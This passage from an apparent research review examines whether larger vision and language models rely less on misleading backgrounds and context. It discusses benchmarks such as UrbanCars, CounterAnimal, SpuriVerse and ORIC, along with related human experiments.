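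The examples helped most on questions about spatial relations. They made no improvement, or made results worse, on tests of recognising things and reading text in images. This fits the distinction between naming an object and using its surroundings. But Wu and colleagues also lowered the limit on each image from 1,536 tokens to 512 to make room for the examples. Coarser images would make small print harder to read, which may explain part of the difference.

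It is also unclear what the examples teach. The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021) points out that a few-shot score depends on both a model's ability to do a task and its ability to guess which task the user wants. Larger models tend to be better at both. On most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that was trained further on each task. In other experiments nost describes, extra examples stopped helping once the instructions were clear enough. This weakens few-shot scores as evidence of new skills more than it weakens the claim about context, because working out from the input what someone wants is itself a use of context.

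### From lower loss to better judgement

Nost accepted most of the argument for scale, agreeing that the loss will keep falling, that it may reach its minimum, and that a model that captured every pattern in human text would have a large share of human abilities. But Nost doubted that the abilities people care about would arrive at a practical scale. They might depend on the last small reduction in loss, which could take more computing power than anyone will ever have.

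Along with this doubt, Nost expected that larger models would be no "smarter" than GPT-2 in any real sense, and that forecast has failed. By September 2025, models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Scale alone does not explain that success, since developers had also begun training models with rewards for correct solutions.

Sutton's own view of large language models only partly supports this case. He told Patel that they clearly use massive computation, but that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, which his essay warned against. He thinks they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. A surgical team that overlooks the fact that a patient has eaten breakfast sees the consequences, while a language model is trained only on what people wrote about such cases. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience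 to overtake language models. Patel replied that imitation could be the starting point for such learning, and that models already revise their approach when an attempt at a problem goes wrong. They disagree partly about whether a change that lasts only as long as the input counts as learning.

Sutskever has also changed his position. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that he did not believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that another student who does well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He also suspected that part of the trouble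 lies in the training tasks, which developers, perhaps unintentionally, design to resemble the public tests. A model could then do very well on those tests and still make elementary mistakes in ordinary work.

### What the training data rewards

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) tested how the mix of examples affects what people and models learn. Participants saw a picture in the middle of a ring of other pictures and numbers, and had to choose a number. During training, the ring included a copy of the central picture, and the right answer was always three steps clockwise from the copy. Participants weren't told this rule. They could either discover it, which meant using the context, or memorise the number that went with each picture.

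Some groups trained on a mix in which every picture was equally likely. For others, a few pictures came up again and again. All the groups did about equally well in training, but they had learned different things:

| Who learned, and from what | Correct on new pictures, where only the rule helps | Correct on old pictures without the clue, where only memory helps |
|---|---|---|
| People, varied examples | 85.7% | 7.3% |
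| People, highly repetitive examples | 17.0% | 97.4% |
| Transformers, varied examples | nearly 100% | about chance |
| Transformers, highly repetitive examples | about chance | nearly 100% |

Chance was about 10 percent. The transformers had only two layers, so using context did not take a large model here. The design still had to be suitable, because two older types of network trained on the same task failed to learn the rule. The experiment is much simpler than ordinary life, since the same clue mattered every time. But it clearly shows that one cannot tell from success in training whether a learner is using the context or its memory.

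The earlier training set of cows and camels can illustrate how the data determines which of two cues a model uses. In that set, 95 percent of the photographs show the animal on its usual background (grass or sand). Suppose that in a second set only 60 percent do. Suppose also that the photographs in both sets are blurred, so the animal's shape indicates the right label only 90 percent of the time, regardless of the background.

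By the odds formula, grass multiplies the odds of a cow by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 in the first set, but only by 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5 in the second. A cow-like shape multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9 in both. For a cow-like shape on sand, the odds of a cow are 9 ÷ 19 in the first set, a probability of 32 percent, and 9 ÷ 1.5 in the second, a probability of 86 percent.

| | Trained on the 95 percent set | Trained on the 60 percent set |
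|---|---|---|
| Loss when using the background alone (guessing gives 0.69) | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Cue that the best rule follows when the two conflict | background | shape |
| Accuracy on new photographs where 95 percent of backgrounds match | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy on cows on sand | 0% | 90% |

The model that labels every cow on sand a camel has learned the best rule for its training set. A larger model would learn the same rule, perhaps more exactly. Changing the data raises accuracy on cows on sand from 0 to 90 percent, but lowers accuracy by five points where the old correlation between animal and background still holds. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on where people will use the model.

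Supporters of scale can fairly reply that in sharp photographs the shape is almost conclusive, so the best rule follows it even in the 95 percent set. A model that still relies on grass has not learned that rule, probably because grass is easy to detect and only 5 percent of the photographs count against using it. But 5 percent of a million cow photographs is 50,000 exceptions, and Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given loss. More parameters and more photographs could therefore stop a model from relying on grass when the animal is clearly visible, though not when blur makes the background the better evidence. Real training sets contain both kinds of photograph, which is one reason researchers can disagree about why CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, performs unusually well on unfamiliar pictures.

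### The limit set by missing information

Both views have a limit that follows from simple probability. Suppose two situations, A and B, produce the same input but require different answers. Given that input, A has probability p ≥ 1/2 and B has probability 1 − p.

The model receives only the input, so it must treat A and B alike. If it gives the right answer for A, it is wrong whenever B is the true situation, which happens with probability 1 − p. If it gives the right answer for B, it is wrong with probability p, which is no better. Any third answer is wrong in both. Choosing at random does not help either. If the model gives A's answer with probability q and B's with probability r, its chance of being right is

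pq + (1 − p)r ≤ p(q + r) ≤ p

because 1 − p is no greater than p, and q + r is no greater than 1. The error on this input is therefore at least 1 − p, the probability of the less likely situation. Nothing in the proof depends on the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the method of training.

Suppose a hospital's records do not state whether patients have eaten, and 10 percent of those due for surgery have eaten. Any model that must choose between "begin" and "postpone" from the record alone will be wrong at least 10 percent of the time. Adding a line to the record that states whether the patient has eaten could remove the error. So could a model that asks, because the answer would give it new information.

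The bound counts errors, not the harm they do. As with the gun-detection cameras, one kind of error may do far more harm than the other, so a cautious hospital might postpone every operation until someone checks. By a similar argument, the expected harm is at least the smaller of two products: the probability that the patient has eaten times the harm of operating anyway, and the probability that the patient has fasted times the harm of a needless delay.

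Cagnetta and colleagues' theory contains a version of the same limit for language. No model's average loss in predicting a word from the previous n tokens can fall below the uncertainty those tokens leave about the word. This minimum depends on the text and falls as n grows. If the breakfast is mentioned 200 tokens before the gap and the model receives only the last 100, adding parameters cannot recover it.

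The bound also applies inside a system, as when an image component drops the detail that a shoe is touching a scale before passing its encoding to the language component. A better image component or a sharper image would help here, since the original photograph showed the contact. People working from the same record face the same limit, but a doctor at the bedside can also see what the record omits, such as the breakfast tray.

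### Where the views part

Critics such as Denning, supporters of scale, and supporters of the data-first view can all accept this limit, and also that larger models have a lower average loss. They disagree about cases in which the input does contain the decisive fact.

| Point in dispute | Critics expect | Supporters of scale expect | Supporters of the data-first view expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on backgrounds | Unfamiliar settings keep misleading models of every size | Larger models rely less on backgrounds, even with the same training images | Reliance follows the correlations in the training images, whatever the model's size |
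| Sensitivity to relevance | Larger models still miss which circumstance matters unless someone points it out | Larger models give more weight to decisive facts and less to distractions | Models improve on the kinds of relevance that their training examples varied |
| Robustness of representations | Encodings lack embodied knowledge and fail where people rely on it | Encodings become more stable under irrelevant changes as models grow | Encodings become stable only under changes like those in the training data |
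| Performance beside experts | Models level off below experts in open-ended situations | The gap closes as models grow | The gap closes where the data records varied cases and their outcomes |

A fair test separates the effects of scale and data by training models of several sizes on the same data, then training models of one size on datasets with different correlations. A fair comparison between models and experts gives both the same facts or the same chance to ask for more.

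## Whether larger image models rely less on backgrounds

The rival predictions about scale and data are easiest to test with backgrounds, because a researcher can change the background and keep the object the same.

### From wildlife cameras to swapped backgrounds

In an early controlled test, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018, *Recognition in Terra Incognita*) trained a classifier on 13,553 wildlife-camera photographs from ten sites in the American Southwest. They then tested it on other photographs from those sites and on photographs of the same kinds of animal from nine new sites in the region. The classifier mislabelled 19.06 percent of the animals at the familiar sites and 41.04 percent at the new ones.

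When the team cropped each photograph to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14 percent at familiar sites and 19.56 percent at new ones. Cropping halved the gap, from 22 points to 11, so the surroundings probably caused much of it, though cropping also enlarges the animal and makes it easier to recognise. The error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites. Lighting, viewing angle and vegetation inside the box vary between sites, as do the cameras, which can leave traces that image models pick up. The paper also shows the effect in single photographs. A commercial program labelled a cow in an alpine pasture with 99 percent confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for cows on a beach.

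In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images, and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The objects belonged to nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. In one set of images, the new background came from another photograph of the same class, and in the other, from a photograph of a randomly chosen class. Both sets were edited in the same way, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background rather than the editing.

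Five ImageNet-trained models lost between 6.0 and 13.6 points of accuracy when the background was random, with the least accurate model losing the most and the most accurate losing 7.8. But the most accurate model was also better than the least accurate at guessing the class from the background alone, with 20.6 percent correct against 15.7 (chance was 11 percent). Both results are consistent with the odds formula, because a better model can extract more evidence from the background and still be harder to mislead if it extracts much more from the object.

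The effect of size alone was less clear. Xiao and colleagues tested a standard network, ResNet-50, and a version of it with wider layers. Random backgrounds reduced the wider network's accuracy more than the standard one's after training on ImageNet (8.7 points against 6.0), but less after training only on the nine classes (12.6 against 14.3). Using sixteen times as many training images barely changed the drop. Training on images with random backgrounds did reduce it. This raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on ordinary photographs.

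The paper's most quoted figure is that for 87.5 percent of the objects, at least one background made the model name the background's class instead of the object's. The team searched for the worst background for each object, so the figure shows what an adversary could do, not how often an ordinary photograph misleads a model.

### CLIP and the source of its robustness

In 2021 the results for OpenAI's CLIP made the problem look much smaller. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest, so it needs no training on the particular classes in a test. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI reported that it lost far less accuracy than ImageNet-trained models on sketches and other unfamiliar versions of ImageNet. The usual measure of this advantage is

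effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy expected after the shift from a model that does equally well on ordinary images

The subtraction matters because a model that is better at everything will also be better on unfamiliar images.

CLIP differed from earlier models in its size, its training method, its use of captions and its 400 million training pairs, any of which could explain its greater robustness. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues varied these factors separately and traced most of the gain to the diversity of the training images. CLIP might also have done well because it had trained on pictures much like those in the tests. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) by removing such pictures from the training set. The largest drop in accuracy, on sketches, was 11.08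 percent of the previous value, so close resemblance explains only a small part of CLIP's performance.

The advantage was also fragile. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that CLIP's effective robustness dropped significantly after a new final layer was trained on ImageNet, even though the image encoder stayed the same. Some of the robustness therefore depended on how the model assigned labels to its image encodings.

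### Worst-group accuracy

As with the cows on sand, an average can hide a shortcut. A dataset called Waterbirds tests for this by pasting birds onto backgrounds of land or water. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3 percent of waterbirds on water but only 70.1 percent of waterbirds on land. For landbirds the figures were 99.1 percent on land and 90.5 percent on water. The average of the four is 87 percent, while the worst-group accuracy is 70.1 percent. In general,

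worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over all groups g, of (images in g labelled correctly ÷ images in g)

UrbanCars is a harder dataset of the same type, with two misleading cues. The model has to decide whether a car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. Each image places the car on an urban or country background, beside an object such as a traffic light or a cow. Two types of car, two backgrounds and two types of object make eight groups. Here is how an imaginary model might score on them:

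| Car | Background | Object beside it | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | Urban | Urban | 98% |
| Urban | Urban | Country | 92% |
| Urban | Country | Urban | 84% |
| Urban | Country | Country | 62% |
| Country | Country | Country | 97% |
| Country | Country | Urban | 90% |
| Country | Urban | Country | 78% |
| Country | Urban | Urban | 55% |

The model's accuracy averages 82 percent over the eight groups and is lowest, at 55 percent, for pickups in the city beside traffic lights. If each cue independently matched the car in 95 percent of ordinary photographs, the model would get about 96 percent of them right, and the problem would be easy to miss.

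Worst-group accuracy also has a weakness, because it can be low even when a model uses no shortcut. Suppose another model ignores the surroundings but answers "country" too often, so it labels 99 percent of country cars and 55 percent of urban cars correctly. Its worst-group accuracy is also 55 percent. To tell the two models apart, one has to compare their accuracy on the same type of car in different surroundings.

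### The study of 194 models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) reports tests of 194 public models that match images to text as CLIP does. The models have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on between 13 million and 12.8 billion samples. Each was tested on ImageNet for general recognition, on UrbanCars for resistance to two misleading cues, and on CelebA, where the task is to tell whether a celebrity's hair is blond and the misleading cue is gender. Models are usually least accurate on blond men in CelebA.

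The team first calculated Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the models by size with their order by score. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

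Two models with ImageNet scores of about 83 percent had worst-group accuracies of 86.4 and 31.2 percent on UrbanCars. A model chosen for its ImageNet score could therefore do very poorly on UrbanCars.

Larger models usually get more and better data too, so these correlations do not isolate the effect of size. A weak dataset could also hide a real benefit of size. Sarridis and colleagues therefore found 11 sets of models that differed in size but shared a family, training data, image resolution and patch size (the width of the squares into which a model divides a picture). Comparing every smaller model with every larger one in its set gives 26 pairs.

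| Test | Average change with larger size | Pairs where the larger model did better | Pairs where it did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | +2.63 points | 25 | 1 |
| CelebA worst-group accuracy | −0.56 points | 10 | 16 |
| UrbanCars worst-group accuracy | −4.22 points | 12 | 13 |

(The remaining UrbanCars pair was a tie.)

These comparisons are much better evidence about size than the correlations, and they count against the prediction that larger models rely less on misleading cues when the data stay the same. But they do not show that size does harm. Nine of the 26 pairs come from SigLIP and SigLIP2, two families trained on a Google dataset, and in those pairs the larger model scored an average of 14.9 points lower on UrbanCars. In the other 17 pairs, the larger model scored an average of 1.5 points higher, with ten results up, six down and one tied. Scores also vary erratically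 with size. In one set, four models of increasing size scored 72.8, 48.8, 70.0 and 78.4 percent, which suggests that chance differences in training matter a great deal. The pairs also overlap, so they provide less evidence than 26 independent comparisons would.

A breakdown of the UrbanCars groups bears more directly on backgrounds:

| Cue that conflicts with the car | Correlation with number of parameters | Correlation with amount of data |
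|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background only | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Neighbouring object only | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models do better almost as consistently when only the background is misleading as when nothing is. The relationship weakens when the neighbouring object conflicts with the car. Perhaps this is because captions name objects more often than settings, so models trained to match pictures to captions learn to respond more to the cow than to the field. These are again plain correlations, without the matching, but they suggest that the headline figure of 0.05 is due more to objects such as traffic lights and cows than to backgrounds.

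Models can usually recognise the car itself. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut the objects out of images before classifying them, and accuracy on UrbanCars sometimes reached 100 percent. Some versions of their method used the correct label to choose the cut-out, so the method is more useful for explaining the errors than for fixing them. Still, it shows that the images contained enough information to classify the cars and that the surroundings caused most of the errors. Patch size matters too. In seven matched comparisons by Sarridis and colleagues, increasing it from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 6.8 points.

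Prompt wording also affected the results. When the team replaced its prompts with 80 standard templates, the correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars worst-group accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, still well below the corresponding 0.49 for data.

### How much the data explains

Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset of about 2 billion image-text pairs, averaged 78.7 percent worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered dataset of similar size, averaged 54.1 percent. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to curation, the selection of better training examples.

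But these averages cover different types of model, so curation may not explain all of the difference. A closer comparison is between CommonPool-1B, an unfiltered collection of about a billion pairs, and DataComp-1B, a filtered collection from the same source. Models trained on each averaged 62.0 percent on UrbanCars, but those trained on the filtered data scored much higher on ImageNet (77.3 percent against 54.0) and CelebA (81.1 against 52.7). Among models of the same family, resolution and patch size, those trained on curated and larger datasets still tended to do better, but the results varied with the type of model.

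Adding data seems to matter most when the dataset is small. Models trained on unfiltered collections of 13 million, 128 million, 1 billion and 12.8 billion pairs had average UrbanCars scores of 21.2, 40.7, 62.0 and 60.8 percent. The last increase in data did not improve the score, although ImageNet accuracy rose by more than 20 points.

These results come from UrbanCars, whose images are pasted together, so a cow may have the wrong size or lighting for the street behind it. The study covers only models that match images to text, with at most 3.6 billion parameters, and not the much larger models that answer questions in sentences.

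### CounterAnimal and the case for larger models

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied real photographs and reached a more favourable conclusion about size. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, they argued that the usual tests overstate CLIP's robustness because researchers designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models. They built CounterAnimal, a test designed around CLIP's own weaknesses. They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife sightings, sorted them by background and ran a small CLIP model on them. For each animal, they put the photographs with the background on which the model did best into an easy group, and those with the background on which it did worst into a hard group. The model recognised 97.62 percent of polar bears on snow, for instance, but 70.91 percent on grass.

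Wang and colleagues found that larger CLIP models lost less accuracy between the easy and hard groups. The table shows their results for models trained on LAION-2B, alongside the UrbanCars results from Sarridis and colleagues for the same model sizes and training dataset.

| Model, from smallest to largest | CounterAnimal, easy | CounterAnimal, hard | Drop in points | Easy odds ÷ hard odds | UrbanCars worst group |
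|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 2.4 | 67.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 2.4 | 72.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 2.2 | 48.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 2.4 | 70.0% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 2.1 | 78.4% |

The drop in points nearly halves from the smallest model to the largest. But an accurate model has less room to fall, so the odds formula gives a fairer comparison. If a model gives the background a fixed weight, changing the background divides the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor. The fifth column estimates this factor, which hardly changes with model size. The estimate is rough because it uses group averages, and each group mixes many animals. This suggests that larger models improve mostly by recognising the animal better, while the background influences them about as much as it does smaller models.

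Wang and colleagues also used effective robustness to adjust for general accuracy, and larger models were still more robust, so size itself may help slightly. *From What to How* (2025) also supports this, since larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling true images of a class from misleading ones.

The two studies' findings on model size conflict less than their titles suggest. Larger models tended to do better on CounterAnimal, which varies the background behind an animal that fills much of the frame, and on UrbanCars when only the background conflicts. The negative UrbanCars result comes from a stricter measure, the minimum over groups that include two conflicting cues. In both studies the largest of the five models did best, but ViT-H/14 did well on animals and badly on cars.

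The two studies also seem to disagree about whether more data helps. Wang and colleagues found that it did not necessarily help. When the training set grew from 400 million pairs to 2 billion, the drop went from 20.9 points to 20.0 for ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14. But Sarridis and colleagues included models trained on far smaller datasets, and in their unfiltered collections the gains from more data stopped at about a billion pairs. Both teams favour better data. On CounterAnimal, a ViT-L/14 trained on the filtered DataComp-1B dropped by 9.4 points, less than the much larger ViT-bigG/14 trained on LAION-2B.

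Wang and colleagues also found that ImageNet-trained models lost less accuracy than CLIP models of the same type. This comparison needs caution because the team chose the hard photographs by finding where a CLIP model failed. A model with different weaknesses would probably do better on them even if it were no more robust in general.

### How much of the drop comes from the background

In real photographs, the background often varies with other features, such as an animal's pose. A flamingo photographed against the sky is usually flying, while one against water is usually standing. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) tried to separate the effect of the background from that of other features by hiding one region of a picture at a time from a CLIP model and measuring how much the model's score for the chosen label fell. It counted a wrong answer as a background error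 if the regions whose hiding lowered the score most were outside the animal.

By this measure, the background explained only 6.23 percent of errors in CounterAnimal's easy group and 7.26 percent in its hard group. Most errors were confusions between similar species, such as a jaguar labelled as a cheetah. But the method may undercount the influence of backgrounds. For example, the jaguar's spotted coat could contribute most of the score for "cheetah", while the grass around it makes the model choose "cheetah" over "jaguar". The method would then attribute the error to the animal.

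Agarwal and colleagues also made new test images, using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes on 20 types of background. Among three models trained on LAION-2B, size made little difference. Background errors were 16.9 percent of all errors for ViT-L/14, 16.4 percent for ViT-H/14 and 17.8 percent for ViT-bigG/14. Shrinking the objects roughly doubled all three shares. The odds formula predicts this increase, since a smaller object supplies weaker evidence.

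In *How Far Is Too Far?* (November 2026), Bersch, Tran and Roig tested degrees of mismatch between objects and backgrounds, rather than dividing backgrounds into usual and unusual. They replaced the original objects in 1,137 scenes with others that were more or less related to them, measuring relatedness by how similarly ten image classifiers encode the two classes. All 35 models they tested, including CLIP, became less accurate as the mismatch grew, losing about 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant pairings. However, some backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural ones, made unrelated objects easier to recognise.

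Bersch and colleagues then examined one model, a ViT-B/16 trained as an ordinary classifier, to find out whether it had missed the object or detected it when it answered wrongly. The model keeps a separate encoding for each image patch, and the team worked out which class each encoding indicated. In some wrong answers, many patches indicated the correct object. The correct class was among the model's top five in 98.7 percent of these cases. A simple rule for choosing between the top two answers corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct answers wrong. It raised overall accuracy by 5.7 points on the images the team had used to choose the rule. But as backgrounds became less related to the object, most of the additional errors were cases in which few patches indicated the object at all, so unusual backgrounds mainly interfered with this model's ability to recognise the object.

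### Models that answer questions about images

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a test for the kind of model most people use, which takes a picture and a question and replies in words. They began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers narrowed these to 194 in which a misleading feature seemed to have caused the error, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. The team then generated pictures with and without each feature and kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three models.

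Random guessing would score 40.7 percent on the resulting multiple-choice questions. All 15 models scored lower than that on the original photographs, the best at 37.9 percent, although they got between 64 and 85 percent of ordinary questions right. The photographs were chosen because GPT-4o had failed on them, which exaggerates the failure, most of all for GPT-4o, which scored 15.3 percent. The generated pictures with the misleading feature are a fairer test. On those, GPT-4o scored 47.0 percent and the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 51.5 percent.

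Two pairs of models allow a rough comparison of size:

| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures with the misleading feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |

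The larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on ordinary questions but worse on misleading ones, while the two Qwen models scored about the same on the generated pictures. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and developers have since released much stronger models. SpuriVerse also covers only misleading features that are present in the image, whereas ORIC, a separate test, includes images where an expected object is missing.

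Part of the difficulty is how models use information they already have. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o that the picture might contain misleading features and asked it to describe them before answering, its score on the same original photographs rose from 16.1 to 41.9 percent. Just asking it to reason step by step raised the score less, to 25.0 percent.

Training improved accuracy far more than extra parameters did in either pair of models. Yang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated pictures of some of the misleading features and tested it on others it had not encountered. Its accuracy rose from 35.2 to 78.4 percent, but its overall performance fell by about 14 points, because the cues that mislead in these questions are helpful in most others. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes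 a method meant to avoid this loss in newer models, including Qwen3.5-9B. The method trains a model to stop inferring an object from its usual background while preserving its correct answers about objects that are present. The paper reports fewer errors from misleading backgrounds, with overall performance steady or better in most tests.

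## How vision-language models handle objects in unexpected scenes

People also misname objects in strange places, so a model that does so may only be making a human mistake. Experiments on people show how large an effect to expect from the surroundings.

### When surroundings help and mislead people

In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) ran ten online experiments with 80 participants each. A box marked an object's position, a photograph appeared, usually for a fifth of a second, and the participant typed one word to name the object.

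Surroundings helped most with small objects. When participants saw only the object, they named 67 percent of the largest objects but 14 percent of the smallest, which were about as wide as a fingertip at arm's length. Showing the whole photograph multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects but only by 1.1 for the largest. The odds formula predicts that small objects benefit more.

The team then varied the surroundings:

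- Slight blurring made no difference, but heavy blurring removed the benefit.
- Cutting the photograph into four pieces and shuffling them did no harm, but shuffling 16 or 64 pieces did.
- A texture with similar colours and patterns but no recognisable content gave no help.
- A glimpse of the scene lasting a fortieth of a second, shown before the object, was enough to help.

People seem to use the rough layout of a scene more than its details. Pasting an object into a scene that did not suit it lowered accuracy below the level for the object with no surroundings.

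People can also learn new associations between objects and scenes without being told what the objects are called. In *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Sarker and colleagues (2022) replaced household objects in a simulated home with invented shapes. Participants watched 40 short clips, then tried to infer which shape was behind a black patch. They did better than chance, though far from perfectly, and participants who were given labels during training did only slightly better. Shapes that belonged in a particular room, as a microwave belongs in a kitchen, were easier to infer than shapes whose placement depended on neighbouring objects.

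Several image models beat the online participants at this task. But participants who trained for longer in a laboratory scored 9.7 points higher than the online group, so the online scores understate what people can do. The models had also trained on large collections of ordinary photographs, which is very different from training on 40 clips.

### How ORIC builds its questions

Contextual incongruity means that an object appears where it is not expected, or is missing where it is expected. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds by asking vision-language models whether a named object is in a photograph. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5 missed a train in an office. In another, it reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

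The photographs come from COCO, a public collection in which people have labelled and outlined the objects. To find objects that were present but unexpected, the team split the objects in each photograph into larger and smaller ones at the median area. They gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, without the picture, and asked whether one of the smaller objects would also be there. If GPT-5's answer was no, the team could use that smaller object in a question whose correct answer was "yes".

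To find objects that are absent but expected, the team used CLIP to pick the most similar photograph in the collection and score how well captions such as "an image contains an oven" fitted it. The highest-scoring objects missing from the original photograph became questions with the answer "no". The full test, ORIC-Bench, has 1,000 questions of each kind on 1,000 photographs.

The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. For the answer "yes", precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the objects present that the model reports.

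F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The team averaged the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". Random guessing scores about 50, and a model that always says "no" scores 33.3, as Llama-3.2-11B-Vision did.

Before building the full test, Li and colleagues ran a small paired test. They took 50 questions from POPE, an older test of the same type, and changed the object each question asked about while keeping the photograph and the correct answer. For a baseball photograph, they replaced "Is there a baseball bat in the image?" with a question about a vehicle, which was also present. For a photograph of a cow in the countryside, they replaced a question about a truck with one about a sheep, which was also absent.

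| Model | Paired test, original objects | Paired test, changed objects | POPE, larger set | ORIC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 96.0 | 58.0 | 87.0 | 74.8 |
| InternVL3-9B | 96.0 | 58.0 | 88.7 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.0 | 58.3 | 88.0 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 60.8 | 88.6 | 78.6 |

(The second figure for InternVL3-9B is probably a misprint, because the model answered only 56 percent of those questions correctly.)

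### What the drop measures

The fall of about 40 points in the paired test is the most striking result, but also the least precise. If a model answers 60 percent of 50 questions correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 46 to 74 percent. The test therefore shows a large fall from 96 percent or more, but doesn't establish its exact size. The 50 original questions were also unusually easy, since the same four models scored only 87 to 89 on the larger set from POPE. Scores drop by 8 to 12 points between that set and ORIC-Bench.

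The paired test used the same photographs but different objects, so visual difficulty could still contribute to the fall. Li and colleagues rule it out because the photographs did not change, but a vehicle behind a baseball game may be harder to make out than the bat, and a cow looks more like a sheep than like a truck.

Object size also matters in the full test, because the "yes" questions use only the smaller objects in each photograph. Small objects make up 44.8 percent of the objects in ORIC-Bench and 27.6 percent in POPE. The paper reports recall separately for small, medium and large objects, which allows a rough correction. GPT-5 found about 88 percent of the objects in POPE and 72 percent in ORIC-Bench. If POPE had the same mix of sizes as ORIC-Bench, GPT-5 would have found about 85 percent. The mix of sizes explains about 3 of the 16 points, and the result for Qwen3-VL-8B is similar.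 The size classes are broad, so the correction may be too small, but unexpectedness probably explains much of the rest.

A comparison with randomly chosen objects separates the two kinds of error:

| Model | Present objects found: random | Present objects found: unexpected | Absent objects rejected: random | Absent objects rejected: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.5% | 71.9% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
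| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.0% | 74.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% |
| InternVL3-9B | 80.9% | 68.8% | 97.8% | 81.8% |

The models missed nearly a fifth of the objects present even when those objects were chosen at random, so many of their misses in ORIC-Bench are unrelated to the scene. False reports of absent objects were rare for random objects, but four to eight times as common when the scene suggested the object.

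GPT-5 helped choose the questions, and the unexpected objects are ones that it failed to predict from a list. There is little sign that this made the test unfairly hard for GPT-5. Its recall fell by 9.6 points between random and unexpected objects, compared with 8.7 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 12.1 for InternVL3-9B.

The test also selects cases in which the scene suggests the wrong answer. When an object is too small or blurred to identify, even a model that combined the evidence perfectly would have to guess from the scene, and it would be wrong. The models also had to answer "yes" or "no", with no credit for saying that they were unsure. A low score therefore shows that a model relies heavily on the scene, but not that doing so is unreasonable. Judging that would require measuring how well people recognise the same objects under the same conditions. The researchers did check 300 questions by hand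 and found errors in 2 percent, but they judged the mismatch between object and scene to be only borderline in about 42 percent.

### Size and training in ORIC

Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 79.55 and GPT-5 scored 78.61, a gap too small to rank them. A fairly small model can therefore match one of the leading models of 2025 on this test. This does not show that adding parameters is useless, because OpenAI has not published GPT-5's parameter count and the two models differ in training data and methods as well as size.

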